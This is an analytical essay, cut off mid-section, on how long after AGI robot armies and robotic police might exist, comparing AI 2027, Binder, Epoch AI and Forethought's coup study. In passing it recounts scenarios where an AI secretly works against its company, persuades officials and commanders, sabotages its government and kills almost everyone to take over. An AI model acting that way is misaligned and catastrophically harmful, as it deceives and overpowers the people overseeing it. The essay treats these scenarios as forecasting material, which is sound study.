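# How Long After AGI Could Robot Armies and Robotic Police Exist? The Published Estimates

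## What the estimates measure

In a robot army, machines do the work of soldiers, and in a robotic police force, they do the work of police officers. To count as either, the machines must be numerous and capable enough to do that work without human enforcers, and no country has either today. Over the past few years, researchers and forecasters have estimated how soon such forces could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at a competitive cost. Some expect robots in military quantities within a few years of AGI, while others expect a decade or more.

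The lag is the time between AGI and a robot force of a stated size and ability. People who publish different lags sometimes disagree about factories, armies, or how capable the AI will be, but they have also timed different things. A reader who misses this will imagine some disagreements and overlook some real ones.

### Where the clock starts

The lag before mass production of robots depends on which AI milestone it is counted from. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a dated story of how advanced AI might arrive, has factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Its fictional AI company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The company announces AGI in July and in December reaches superintelligence, which is AI much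 better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The lag is therefore about 21 months from the coder, 17 from the AGI announcement and 12 from superintelligence.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) starts from AGI in very nearly the sense given above. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes no superintelligence or new technology and still expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. That looks slower than 17 months, but in *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives five months after AGI, designs the robots and manages the building of the factories, whereas Binder's AGI never gets smarter. Binder regards these assumptions as conservative. Someone who expects superintelligence soon after AGI should therefore expect a shorter lag than Binder's, even if they accept Binder's economics.

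*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots a year the world could be making three years after robots become able to do most of the manual tasks that people can do. It assumes that this ability sets off enormous demand. Reading the estimate as a lag from AGI introduces two opposite errors. It leaves out the time AGI would take to get robots working that well. But the study also assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly sets aside the help that robots could give in building more robots, so AGI might well expand production faster than the figures suggest. Which error is larger depends on how hard robotics turns out to be, which can't be determined from manufacturing capacity.

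*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people could use AI to seize a state, has the most demanding starting point. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can also control robots able to replace human soldiers. Since this definition already includes the robotics, the remaining question is mostly whether armies and governments will arm the robots.

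### Where it stops

The end point of an estimate can be a production rate, meaning the number of robots the world makes in a year, or a stock, meaning the number in existence at a given moment. A million robots a month is a rate, equal to 12 million a year, but the stock may be only a few million on the day factories first reach it. Denain and Rivière think a rate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after demand takes off. That is the annualised rate at the end of the third year, so factories would have made fewer humanoids during the year itself. Binder writes of robot production reaching tens of millions of units, which could mean yearly output or a running total.

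The estimates also differ in what they count as a robot. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world made about 50 million robots of all kinds in 2025. Two-thirds were wheeled machines, mostly vacuum cleaners, and nearly all the rest were drones. The million a month in *AI 2027* includes various designs, while the 5 to 10 million a year includes only humanoids.

Forecasters usually describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If factories make 10,000 robots in their first year, output doubles every year, and no robot wears out, then output over the first four years is 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, and 80,000, for a total stock of 150,000. After seven years the stock is 1.27 million, roughly the size of the United States' active-duty military. More than half of those robots were made in the seventh year, so for most of the period the stock was far smaller than that military.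 If output instead doubles every six months, starting from 5,000 in the first half-year, the stock passes 1.27 million after four years.

The published doubling times measure different things. Binder's best-known figure, about a year, is for the total output of an economy that has already automated its labour. Denain and Rivière's figure, six months, is for recent yearly production of humanoid robots, which started from a very small base, and they doubt that the trend is reliable. The two figures can both be right. In Binder's account of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time, and robot production rises from near zero into the tens of millions over a similar period. The economy-wide figure is a poor guide to those early years, when there are few robots.

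### How big is an army?

Congress authorised 1,302,800 active-duty US personnel for fiscal year 2026, including 454,000 in the Army, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on the annual defence bill. The total excludes the Coast Guard. Actual strength differs slightly from the authorised number. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* gives 1.34 million on active duty in fiscal year 2025. China's armed forces, the largest in the world, have about 2,035,000 personnel.

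Police are harder to count. The FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026) reports 751,989 full-time sworn officers in the United States, based on data that agencies submit voluntarily. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2026) counts about 134,000 full-time federal officers in 2023. The two figures add up to about 886,000, but this probably counts some people twice because federal agencies also contribute to the FBI's data.

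The battalion, an army unit of several hundred soldiers and sometimes around a thousand, is at the small end of the range. It is included because, as Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If "a few battalions" means 2,500 soldiers, China's military is about 800 times as large, a difference of nearly ten doublings. If the stock of robots doubles every year, two forecasters who agree about everything in robotics and economics could publish dates almost a decade apart, only because one is estimating when there will be enough robots for a coup and the other when there will be enough to match a great power's army. The number of robots is hardly a constraint on a coup even now. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, several times the number of soldiers in a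 few battalions, though most of those machines can do little useful work.

At a million robots a month, it would take under six weeks to build as many robots as the US has active-duty troops, and a little over three weeks to match the FBI's count of police. These comparisons give only a sense of scale, because they assume that every robot goes to the army or the police. In *AI 2027*, most of the new industrial capacity goes into building more capacity. If the armed forces received one robot in twenty and output stayed at a million a month, matching the active-duty force would take 26 months.

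The comparisons also assume that one robot replaces one person, but nobody knows the true ratio. Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. If machines could work nearly all those hours, about 180,000 of them would supply the same hours as 752,000 officers. Breakdowns, charging and the variety of the work would raise that number. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' categories for federal officers' duties range from patrol and criminal investigation to court operations and corrections, and a machine fit for patrol might be useless in an investigation. A headcount of soldiers has a similar weakness because it includes many people who repair vehicles or run offices.

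### Four parts of the lag

Between AGI and a working robot force, four things have to happen:

- **Capability.** Robots become able to do the work, which takes both the machine and the software that controls it.
- **Factories.** Companies convert existing plants to robot production or build new ones.
- **Growth.** Output rises until the stock reaches the required size.
- **Fielding.** Armies and police forces test the machines, buy them, settle who may give them orders, and put them to use in place of people.

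Almost no study gives all four equal attention. Binder covers capability briefly, arguing that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that industrial arms have long had more precision and force than a human arm. If that is right, this part of the lag is short, but if dexterity or reliability takes longer to achieve, Binder's estimate of a few years should be counted from a point later than AGI. Binder grants that regulation and slow adoption would delay fielding, but thinks at least one country would always go ahead.

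Forethought's study, by contrast, assumes capable robots exist and focuses on how they enter military service. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but worries that competition with a rival could rush them into using these systems. This happens in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI advisers persuade American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the commanders set aside their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop.

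| Work | Clock starts | Clock stops | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder, AGI or superintelligence, all in 2027 | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | All four, with superintelligence in charge; fielding only in outline |
| Binder | AGI, with no superintelligence afterwards | Tens of millions of robots | Factories and growth in detail; capability and fielding by argument |
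| Denain and Rivière | Robots able to do most manual tasks | A yearly production rate three years on | Factories and growth |
| Forethought | AI beyond top experts, able to control robot soldiers | A small group able to seize power | Fielding |

Adding up the best estimates of each part gives too long a lag, because the parts can overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that capability takes one year, factories one, growth two and fielding two, for a total of six years end to end. A company confident in its robots might build the factory while engineers finish the design, and an army might run its trials on early models while output grows. With that much overlap, the same four parts fit into three years. But output cannot grow until there are plants, and an army cannot learn much from testing a robot that is still being designed. The amount of overlap depends partly on money and willingness to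 take risks, since building a factory early means betting on a robot that may not work.

### A later AGI date

The date of AGI is a separate question from the lag, and people disagree about it far more widely. Binder wrote in August 2026 that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and called a few years of slow adoption a rounding error by comparison. With a five-year lag, a robot force would exist in 2035 or 2055, depending on which date is right.

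So a forecaster can change the predicted calendar year substantially without changing the lag. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A reader who accepts the later dates can shift the whole scenario later and keep its 17 months between AGI and mass production of robots.

The lag would probably change as well, because the robot industry keeps growing in the meantime. If AGI came later, there would be more factories and a larger starting capacity, the yearly output from which the scale-up begins. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to rise from about 16,000 in 2025 to an annual rate of roughly 200,000 by the end of 2027, a little over three and a half doublings, even with growth slowing from its present pace. If output after AGI doubled every six months, starting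 from the higher figure would shorten the growth part of the lag by nearly two years. It would shorten fielding much less, unless armies and police forces had used the extra time to try out the robots.

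## Scenario forecasts: AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

*AI 2027* puts 17 months between AGI and a million robots a month. That figure comes from a story, so a reader can examine the events behind it one by one. The five authors wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next, and scrapped many complete drafts. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments, companies and AIs, and took comments from more than 100 people.

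### Where the 17 months go

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder by March 2027, which makes its progress on algorithms four times as fast. This research produces better AI researchers, which speed it up further, to ten times the original pace by June and fifty times by September. In October a leak reveals signs that OpenBrain's best AI is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the scenario's "race" ending, and 6–4 to stop and reassess in its "slowdown" ending. The forecast of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 comes from the race ending.

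In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and spends the next few months winning the trust of officials and the public. Once it has persuaded the American and Chinese militaries to enter an arms race, both countries set up special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and governments waive the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, taking instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

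Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say exactly when the zones open, but the story has reached mid-2028 when they appear. So the 17 months consist of about five months of further AI progress, six months of politics and persuasion, and six months of building. Someone who thinks the factories would take twice as long would add six months, while someone who thinks governments would take years to give an AI its own economic zones would add much more.

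The starting date is also a little uncertain. The AI that OpenBrain announces as AGI in July 2027 is cheap and better than the company's typical employee, but sceptics in the story can still list things it can't do. If AGI strictly means AI that can do "nearly all the cognitive work people can do", it might arrive some months after the announcement, and the lag would be closer to 12 months than to 17.

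In 2029 both countries have their new weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers unnoticed, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new interceptors for ballistic missiles. Then the two sides sign a treaty that ends the buildup, and the robots never fight a war. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and much of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the few survivors.

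In this ending, robots matter mainly for the economy. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a hostile AI could move against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. An AI that can kill nearly everyone with a disease needs far fewer robots for fighting than for keeping the power stations running afterwards. The 2030 takeover is therefore poor evidence about when a robot army could defeat a human one.

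### Converting the car factories

AI 2027 describes the factory stage mostly in its slowdown ending. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The factories' owners are eager to sell because they expect huge profits from the new designs.

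This arithmetic assumes that a robot takes as much factory capacity as a car, so making a million robots a month would require the equivalent of every car factory in the country. Many robots are much smaller than a car, which would reduce the capacity needed. The million includes humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and a footnote adds that many of the machines can't move at all and are new kinds of machine tool. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast, Kokotajlo also listed mining and construction robots, and described the whole collection as a package for building more factories. A million of these a month would transform an economy, but only some of them could carry a weapon or patrol a street.

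In AI 2027, OpenBrain begins buying plants to convert to robot production in February 2028, and in the slowdown ending output is on course to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. Even if the converted plants were making 100,000 robots a month by the end of February, output would have to double about every five weeks to reach a million in four months. AI 2027 estimates that an economy of robots building robots would take about a year to double at this stage, so nearly all of the early growth must come from taking over existing plants, machines and suppliers.

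AI 2027 bases its estimate of how fast factories could be converted on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. It assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar change about five times faster. Kokotajlo explained the factor of five in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in September 2025. He argued that the best people in most fields are much better than the merely very good, which suggests that human ability hasn't reached a natural ceiling. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he reasoned, a superintelligence should manage at least twice Musk's speed. That would be at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and the team guessed "maybe like five".

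This is weak evidence for a number that much of the forecast depends on. Differences between companies show that good managers waste less time than bad ones, but not how long the work would take if no time were wasted. Some steps in opening a factory, such as shipping a heavy press across an ocean, take a while however good the planning is. If AI could remove every delay caused by poor planning but couldn't shorten the physical steps, a fivefold speed-up would be possible only if poor planning accounted for at least four-fifths of the wartime schedule.

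Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, also objected that lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to learn new tools often delay technology even when there is a lot of money to be made. Kokotajlo agreed that such obstacles would slow the robots down "enormously", and said this was why the build-up takes a whole year in the scenario. Kokotajlo added that the wartime record already includes these obstacles, since people faced and overcame them in the 1940s, so anyone who thinks superintelligence would overcome them faster should apply the speed-up to the whole record. A single hard limit, such as a mineral in short supply, would be different, but Kokotajlo had looked into several minerals that critics proposed and found that none came close to changing the scenario.

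The answer works well for permits and untrained workers, since a wartime government could deal with the permits and an AI instructor could train the workers. It works less well for the physical steps, because it assumes that AI would shorten them by the same factor as everything else. If superintelligence could only double the wartime pace, the six months of building would become 15, and the lag from the AGI announcement would grow from 17 months to 26. With no speed-up at all, the building would take 30 months and the lag would be 41.

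AI 2027 acknowledges how uncertain its growth projection is. It cites a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes the remark with "a massive grain of salt", and would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

The wartime comparison also depends on wartime motivation. Rodriguez found it easier to believe that companies could convert the car factories than that they would. Kokotajlo expected them to, first because a country that held back while its rival built a self-expanding robot industry would lose the next war. His second reason was that investors who had made a fortune from superintelligence would be keen to fund its next projects. That would hold even without a rival, though it probably wouldn't get governments to clear away the red tape. An international agreement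 would slow everything down, and Kokotajlo hoped for one but didn't expect it.

### A doubling time of about a year

After the conversion, growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more robots and factories. AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy with no outside suppliers would double in about a year. It predicts faster doubling at first, because the zones can buy steel, motors and electricity from the human economy and strip old equipment for parts. This advantage fades as the robot economy outgrows its suppliers and has to open its own mines.

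The doubling time is based on a comparison with a car plant. Tesla's Shanghai factory covers 4.5 million square feet and makes about 750,000 cars a year. At two tons each, that is 1.5 million tons of cars. The authors had no weight for the factory, so they estimated it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons. It is probably lighter, since a skyscraper needs stronger supports. The factory therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than five months, and the authors suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year.

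This comparison is a reasonable check on the order of magnitude, but it omits the weight of much of the economy that has to double. A car plant receives finished parts and sheet steel from other companies, and the calculation leaves out the parts plants, steelworks, mines and power stations that supply them. Including these would lengthen the doubling time, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. The authors don't rely on it alone, and say they broadly agree with Forethought's model of the same process.

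In AI 2027, economic growth also speeds up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) within a few years. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so this implies a doubling time of seven or eight months.

AI 2027 doesn't estimate when its robot force would become as large as a human one, but its figures can be used to do so. If output climbed steadily from 100,000 robots a month in the middle of 2028 to a million a month in December, the zones would have made about 2.3 million by the end of the year. If the armed forces got one in twenty, they would have about 120,000, less than a tenth of the US active-duty headcount. If output then doubled every seven and a half to twelve months, the military's share would match that headcount between January and March 2030, about 30 to 32 months after the AGI announcement. However, the million a month seems to cover both countries'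 zones. If America made only half, its robot force would not reach that size until between July and December 2030, three years or more after AGI. Neither date matters in the scenario, because the treaty comes before both.

The scenario implies a lag closer to three years than to 17 months for a robot army as large as America's. A country at war might shorten that lag by giving its army half the robots instead of one in twenty.

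Kokotajlo speculated to 80,000 Hours that a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, as grass does using sunlight and a little water, or even every few hours, as algae do. These rates were an upper bound on what physics allows. He placed the human wartime economy first, then early robots, then several rounds of better robots, and only then the very short doubling times.

The claim that superintelligence would create a robot economy "in months" also comes from this interview, but the phrase is from Luisa Rodriguez's written summary of the episode. In the conversation, Kokotajlo spoke of a whole year to build up the robot economy. The two agree if "months" means twelve months, but readers who take it to mean three or four will think his forecast was much faster than it was.

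### Slower AI, faster robots

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its suspect AI and builds safer ones. As a result, superintelligence arrives four months later than in the race ending, but the robots arrive about six months earlier.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AGI announced | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | Around mid-2028 | Announced February 2028, running by May |
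| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Lag from AGI announcement | 17 months | About 11 months |
| Lag from superintelligence | 12 months | About 2 months |
| New forces | New weapons on both sides in 2029 | A small robot army in May 2028 |

This is partly because building starts before superintelligence in the slowdown ending. By February 2028 OpenBrain has an AI that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and America and China announce their zones that month. The million a month is also only a projection, and AI 2027 doesn't report whether the factories achieve it. Even so, the same authors used the same assumptions about conversion in both endings, and the lag from superintelligence still differs by a factor of six. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team made the slowdown ending by assuming an acceptable outcome and looking for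 the smallest change to the story that could lead to it. The robot dates in that ending are therefore better treated as a by-product of this method than as a second estimate.

In this ending, the robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement by May 2028. According to a footnote, progress is rapid because AI designers need much less real-world testing than human engineers, have excellent simulations, and can learn from the large fleets of robots that several technology companies have built by 2027. Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet. A robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI in its own body, which is good enough for most simple jobs. Relying on a connection would be a serious weakness for a military force, since an enemy would try to cut it.

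Kokotajlo expects control to be the easy part and making enough robots to take longer. In the interview, he imagined a superintelligence steering the arms of a prototype such as Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and thought it would learn to weld or drive screws very quickly. The supporting argument is that people can do these tasks, so the laws of physics must allow a machine that does them too. That establishes that such a robot is possible, but not how many months of breakdowns and redesigns lie between a prototype and a machine that an army can depend on. Neither ending explores that question.

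### An army without a police force

In AI 2027, robots are in short supply in May 2028, and the Pentagon gets first priority. Most of the new machines go to factories and building sites, while many others are drones and missiles of various sizes. AI 2027 describes the robot army as much smaller than human armies but much more advanced. It exists ten months after the AGI announcement, which is probably the earliest date in either ending for anything that could be called a robot army. It still isn't a robot force in the sense used here, because human soldiers still do most of the work.

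Neither ending of AI 2027 describes machines patrolling streets or making arrests. The closest thing to robotic police is a government surveillance system in the slowdown ending, which is run by a superintelligence and by 2029 is mostly limited to real crime. Around 2030, the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup follows, with help from drones.

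There is little need for robotic police in either ending of AI 2027. In the race ending, the public comes to like and trust the AI, and people who lose their jobs live well on a basic income. In the slowdown ending, a superintelligence is good enough at public relations to smooth over a lot of dissent. The absence of robotic police is therefore weak evidence about how soon they could exist. The scenario's May 2028 robots seem physically capable of much police work if a government wanted to use them for it.

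An appendix to *AI 2027* on power grabs describes how, once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots became stronger than the human military, the AI army's loyalty would decide who held power. After taking over, a dictator could rely on a "fully loyal AI security service" instead of people who might turn traitor. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether this service would consist of robots, software or both, and gives no date for it except that it would come after the takeover.

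### The dates have moved

Alexander answered "Sort of no" when asked at publication, in Astral Codex Ten, whether the team really expected events to move this fast. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. By the 80,000 Hours interview in September 2025, it was 2029, and he gave an 80% to 90% chance of AGI within about ten years. If AGI arrived during 2029 and factories still took 17 months to reach a million robots a month, they would reach that rate between mid-2030 and mid-2031.

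Since then the dates have moved closer again. The team now publishes regular forecasts through the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded. They track a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

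The next update, in mid-2026, moved the dates slightly closer again. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events so far and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One team member was more cautious, giving it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All of these forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Adding a robot lag to them therefore gives an earlier date than a forecast that allowed for political delays.

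The authors have not revised the robot stage in this way. The notes they added to the scenario in July, November and December 2025 all concern the arrival of advanced AI, and the mid-2026 update contains no robot production figures. Kokotajlo presents the team's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a proposal for what should happen, not as a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

In the story, superintelligence arrives nine months after the coder, but the team's later modelling changed that gap. In an explanation of the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland calculated a gap of one year using Kokotajlo's assumptions. The gap grew to 1.75 years when he substituted his own value for one of them, how quickly AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run. If reaching a million robots a month still takes 12 months after superintelligence, the total lag from the coder would be 24 months in the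 first case and 33 in the second, compared with 21 in the story. The mid-2026 update made very fast progress after the coder somewhat less likely, because the model now includes the time it takes to train each new AI.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. Much as in *AI 2027*, progress accelerates once AI can do AI research. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, hundreds of millions of copies make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

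Factories then move from human management to AI directing human workers, and finally to robots doing the physical work as well. Aschenbrenner gives no dates for these steps and no number of robots, so the essays don't give a lag as exact as the 17 months, but they do put a rough limit on it. Aschenbrenner grants that robotics could delay superintelligence's effects on the physical world by a few years, but doesn't expect a longer delay. Engineers would have to solve the remaining software problems, test machines in real time, and build the first generation of robots before robots could build their own factories. With superintelligence by about 2030, this would put robot-run factories in the first half of the 2030s or a little earlier.

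Aschenbrenner expects so short a delay because he regards robotics as mainly a software problem, with the hardware well on its way. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but no comparable record exists of robots handling objects, so researchers have to use simulation and other substitutes. If they haven't solved the software problem by the time AGI arrives, he expects millions of automated researchers to take over.

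Kokotajlo relies on the same argument, so the agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. The argument also covers only part of the problem, because better software could make existing robots far more useful but wouldn't produce the large number an army needs. Aschenbrenner's few years must also allow time for factories and suppliers, and the essays don't estimate how many robots these could produce. After that point, Aschenbrenner suggests economic growth of 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings in a year. At 30%, an economy takes about 2.6 years to double, so this range runs from well slower than *AI 2027* to much faster.

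Aschenbrenner also argues, more boldly, that a lead of only a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive in war. He compares it to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of a few decades produced a very one-sided result. Robot armies and drone swarms would contribute, but he expects entirely new weapons to matter more, and thinks an early superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone. Someone could therefore accept the argument for a decisive lead while believing that robot soldiers were ten years off.

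Aschenbrenner, unlike Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes robotic police. He writes that a dictator with superintelligence could use millions of robots to enforce the law and could make both the army and the police perfectly obedient, which would end coups and uprisings. He treats the two forces as arriving together and offers no separate reasoning about the police, such as whether robots capable of combat could also settle disputes between neighbours.

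### What a scenario can establish

A forecast written as a story has to put events in order and explain how each one leads to the next. *AI 2027* shows that a lag of 17 months requires no new physics and no single absurd step, provided that superintelligence comes quickly, governments clear the way and factory conversion runs at several times the wartime speed. A critic can identify a step that looks wrong and estimate how much time it would add, which would be impossible if the forecast gave only a date.

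Readers can't tell from a story alone how probable it is, and added detail tends to make it more convincing but less likely. Suppose the robot stage needs five things to happen on schedule, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. All five will happen on schedule only about a third of the time. Delays can also be much longer than time savings, since a step that takes six months in the story can't finish more than six months early but could easily be delayed by several years. So the average of all the plausible lags is probably longer than the one in the scenario, even for a reader who finds every step reasonable.

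AI 2027 presents its pace of AI progress in 2027 as roughly a median guess for that stage, but says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A year's progress in the scenario could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, not counting the time needed to convert factories.

A scenario can still be checked against events, as the AI Futures Project has done for the software half. The robot half is mostly set too far ahead to check, but one assumption can be tested soon, that several technology companies will have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them by 2027. Denain and Rivière forecast that production will reach about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, which would arguably count as large. That is about a sixtieth of the rate *AI 2027* reaches twelve months later, although that rate includes many machines that aren't humanoids.

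## When analyses of AI-enabled coups expect automated militaries

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues date their small robot army to May 2028. Forethought published a study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in the same month. Neither its main text nor the footnotes to its chapters on military AI give a year for a fully automated military, or a lag between advanced AI and such a military. The three authors wanted to persuade governments and AI companies to prepare, and for that they only needed to argue that automated armies could plausibly arrive soon.

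The study is still useful for estimating the lag because it gives two reasons the lag might be short and puts the number of machines that would matter in the thousands rather than the millions.

### The years 2030 and 2035

Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years (by 2030 or 2035, counting from April 2025). The supporting footnote cites several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI possible by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in 5 to 10 years. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answers ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. So "5 or 10 years" is what many informed people considered possible rather than a median forecast, even for AI alone.

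The year 2030 also appears in one of the study's illustrative scenarios, as the date when the US government launches a single national AI project, not when it has a robot army. The project's head then replaces the human researchers with AI and approaches superintelligence. The military deploys AI-designed drones, tanks and communication networks only after that, and the scenario gives no timing for this last step beyond the word "soon".

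The year 2030 appears a third time in a calculation about computer chips. By then, the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so if AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent AIs. That many AIs could be a large workforce for designing weapons, but the calculation can't be used to estimate how many machines an army would own.

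### Robots as part of the premise

Forethought's premise already includes robot soldiers, so an estimate that starts from AGI has to add the time between AGI and AI that can run a robot soldier.

The study gives a reason to think this gap would be short. Once AI can do the research that improves AI software and hardware, progress might become so fast that many new abilities arrive at around the same time. A footnote cites then-unpublished work by Davidson, who estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at the recent pace in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research.

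This is better evidence about software than about robot soldiers. Even Davidson puts the chance of so large a jump below 50%, and three years of progress in AI models doesn't mean the same progress in robots' hands, joints and batteries. According to the study, robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at every task.

It does expect them to be cheap. It cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. An army wouldn't have to wait for the lower price, because even at $18 an hour, a robot working around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year and cover the hours of about four full-time soldiers.

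Davidson also gave a reason to doubt that the abilities would all arrive together. In an interview about the study in episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*, he said that AI had become persuasive sooner than he had expected, but that he expected strategic planning to come somewhat later than coding and mathematics. Computers can check code and calculations automatically, which gives an AI quick feedback, while a plan that depends on how a whole society reacts can take a long time to succeed or fail.

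Soldiering is probably more like planning than coding in this respect. Simulators would help, but an army would want to test how a robot copes with mud, smoke and a jammed radio link before trusting it, and those tests take place in real time. If they delayed capable robot soldiers until two years after AGI, every lag based on the study's premise would be two years longer when counted from AGI.

### How competition could hurry an army

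The study makes two separate arguments that weapons could arrive sooner. Competition between states could shorten the time it takes to field them, and AI research could shorten the time it takes to design and build them.

The argument from competition is that AI-controlled machines will eventually be faster, cleverer and more precise than human soldiers, so an army that kept its humans would lose to one that replaced them. Each state can see this and therefore has a reason to automate before its rivals do. Forethought expects AI to add to the pressure by speeding up weapons research. If research ran ten times faster, for example, an army that delayed buying new equipment by one year could fall ten years behind by today's standards. War, or the threat of it, would make the risks of hasty deployment seem even smaller.

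All this makes some hurry likely, but it doesn't imply a specific number of months or years. The study says full automation "won't happen overnight" and predicts that governments and armies will introduce it gradually.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Davidson said he expected AI to surpass the best people at tasks such as designing weapons and controlling military systems "maybe in the next few years". But he called the speed of military automation a big question, since armies might go slowly and cautiously or might rush because of China. He was confident only that the vast majority of military power would end up in fully automated systems "in the fullness of time". He also allowed that automated military systems might not appear until years after an AI company first developed superhuman AI.

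That last remark is probably the closest Davidson came to giving Wiblin a lag between advanced AI and automated forces, but he mentioned it in passing as a possibility, not an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that "years" means two to five. If the study's AI arrived in 2030, automated forces would follow between 2032 and 2035, and if it arrived in 2035, they would follow between 2037 and 2040. Someone could therefore find Davidson's warning entirely persuasive and still expect no automated army until the late 2030s.

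Fear of coups could itself lengthen the lag, especially if officials take the study seriously. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a military might be slow to adopt the technology because it was worried about coups. Wiblin added that the US Congress, which has a large say in what the military buys, might resist automation until someone convinced it that the machines were safe.

Wiblin also pointed out that competition gives a country a reason only to match what its rival is actually doing. He had no sense that China was embedding AI throughout its armed forces, though he acknowledged that intelligence agencies might know more. If each country is waiting to see what the other does, the pace of adoption could stay slow for years and then pick up quickly once either moves.

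The argument from competition is in some tension with another part of the study, where Forethought worries that a single AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. It suggests that a government could give its project a lead of many years by centralising AI development. A country that far ahead of its foreign rivals would have little military need to rush, though its leaders might rush anyway if they didn't know how far ahead they were or had reasons to exaggerate the danger. Someone who expects one country to dominate AI should therefore give the argument less weight than someone who expects a close race.

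### How research could shorten a build-up

The second argument is Forethought's claim that AI from a single project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

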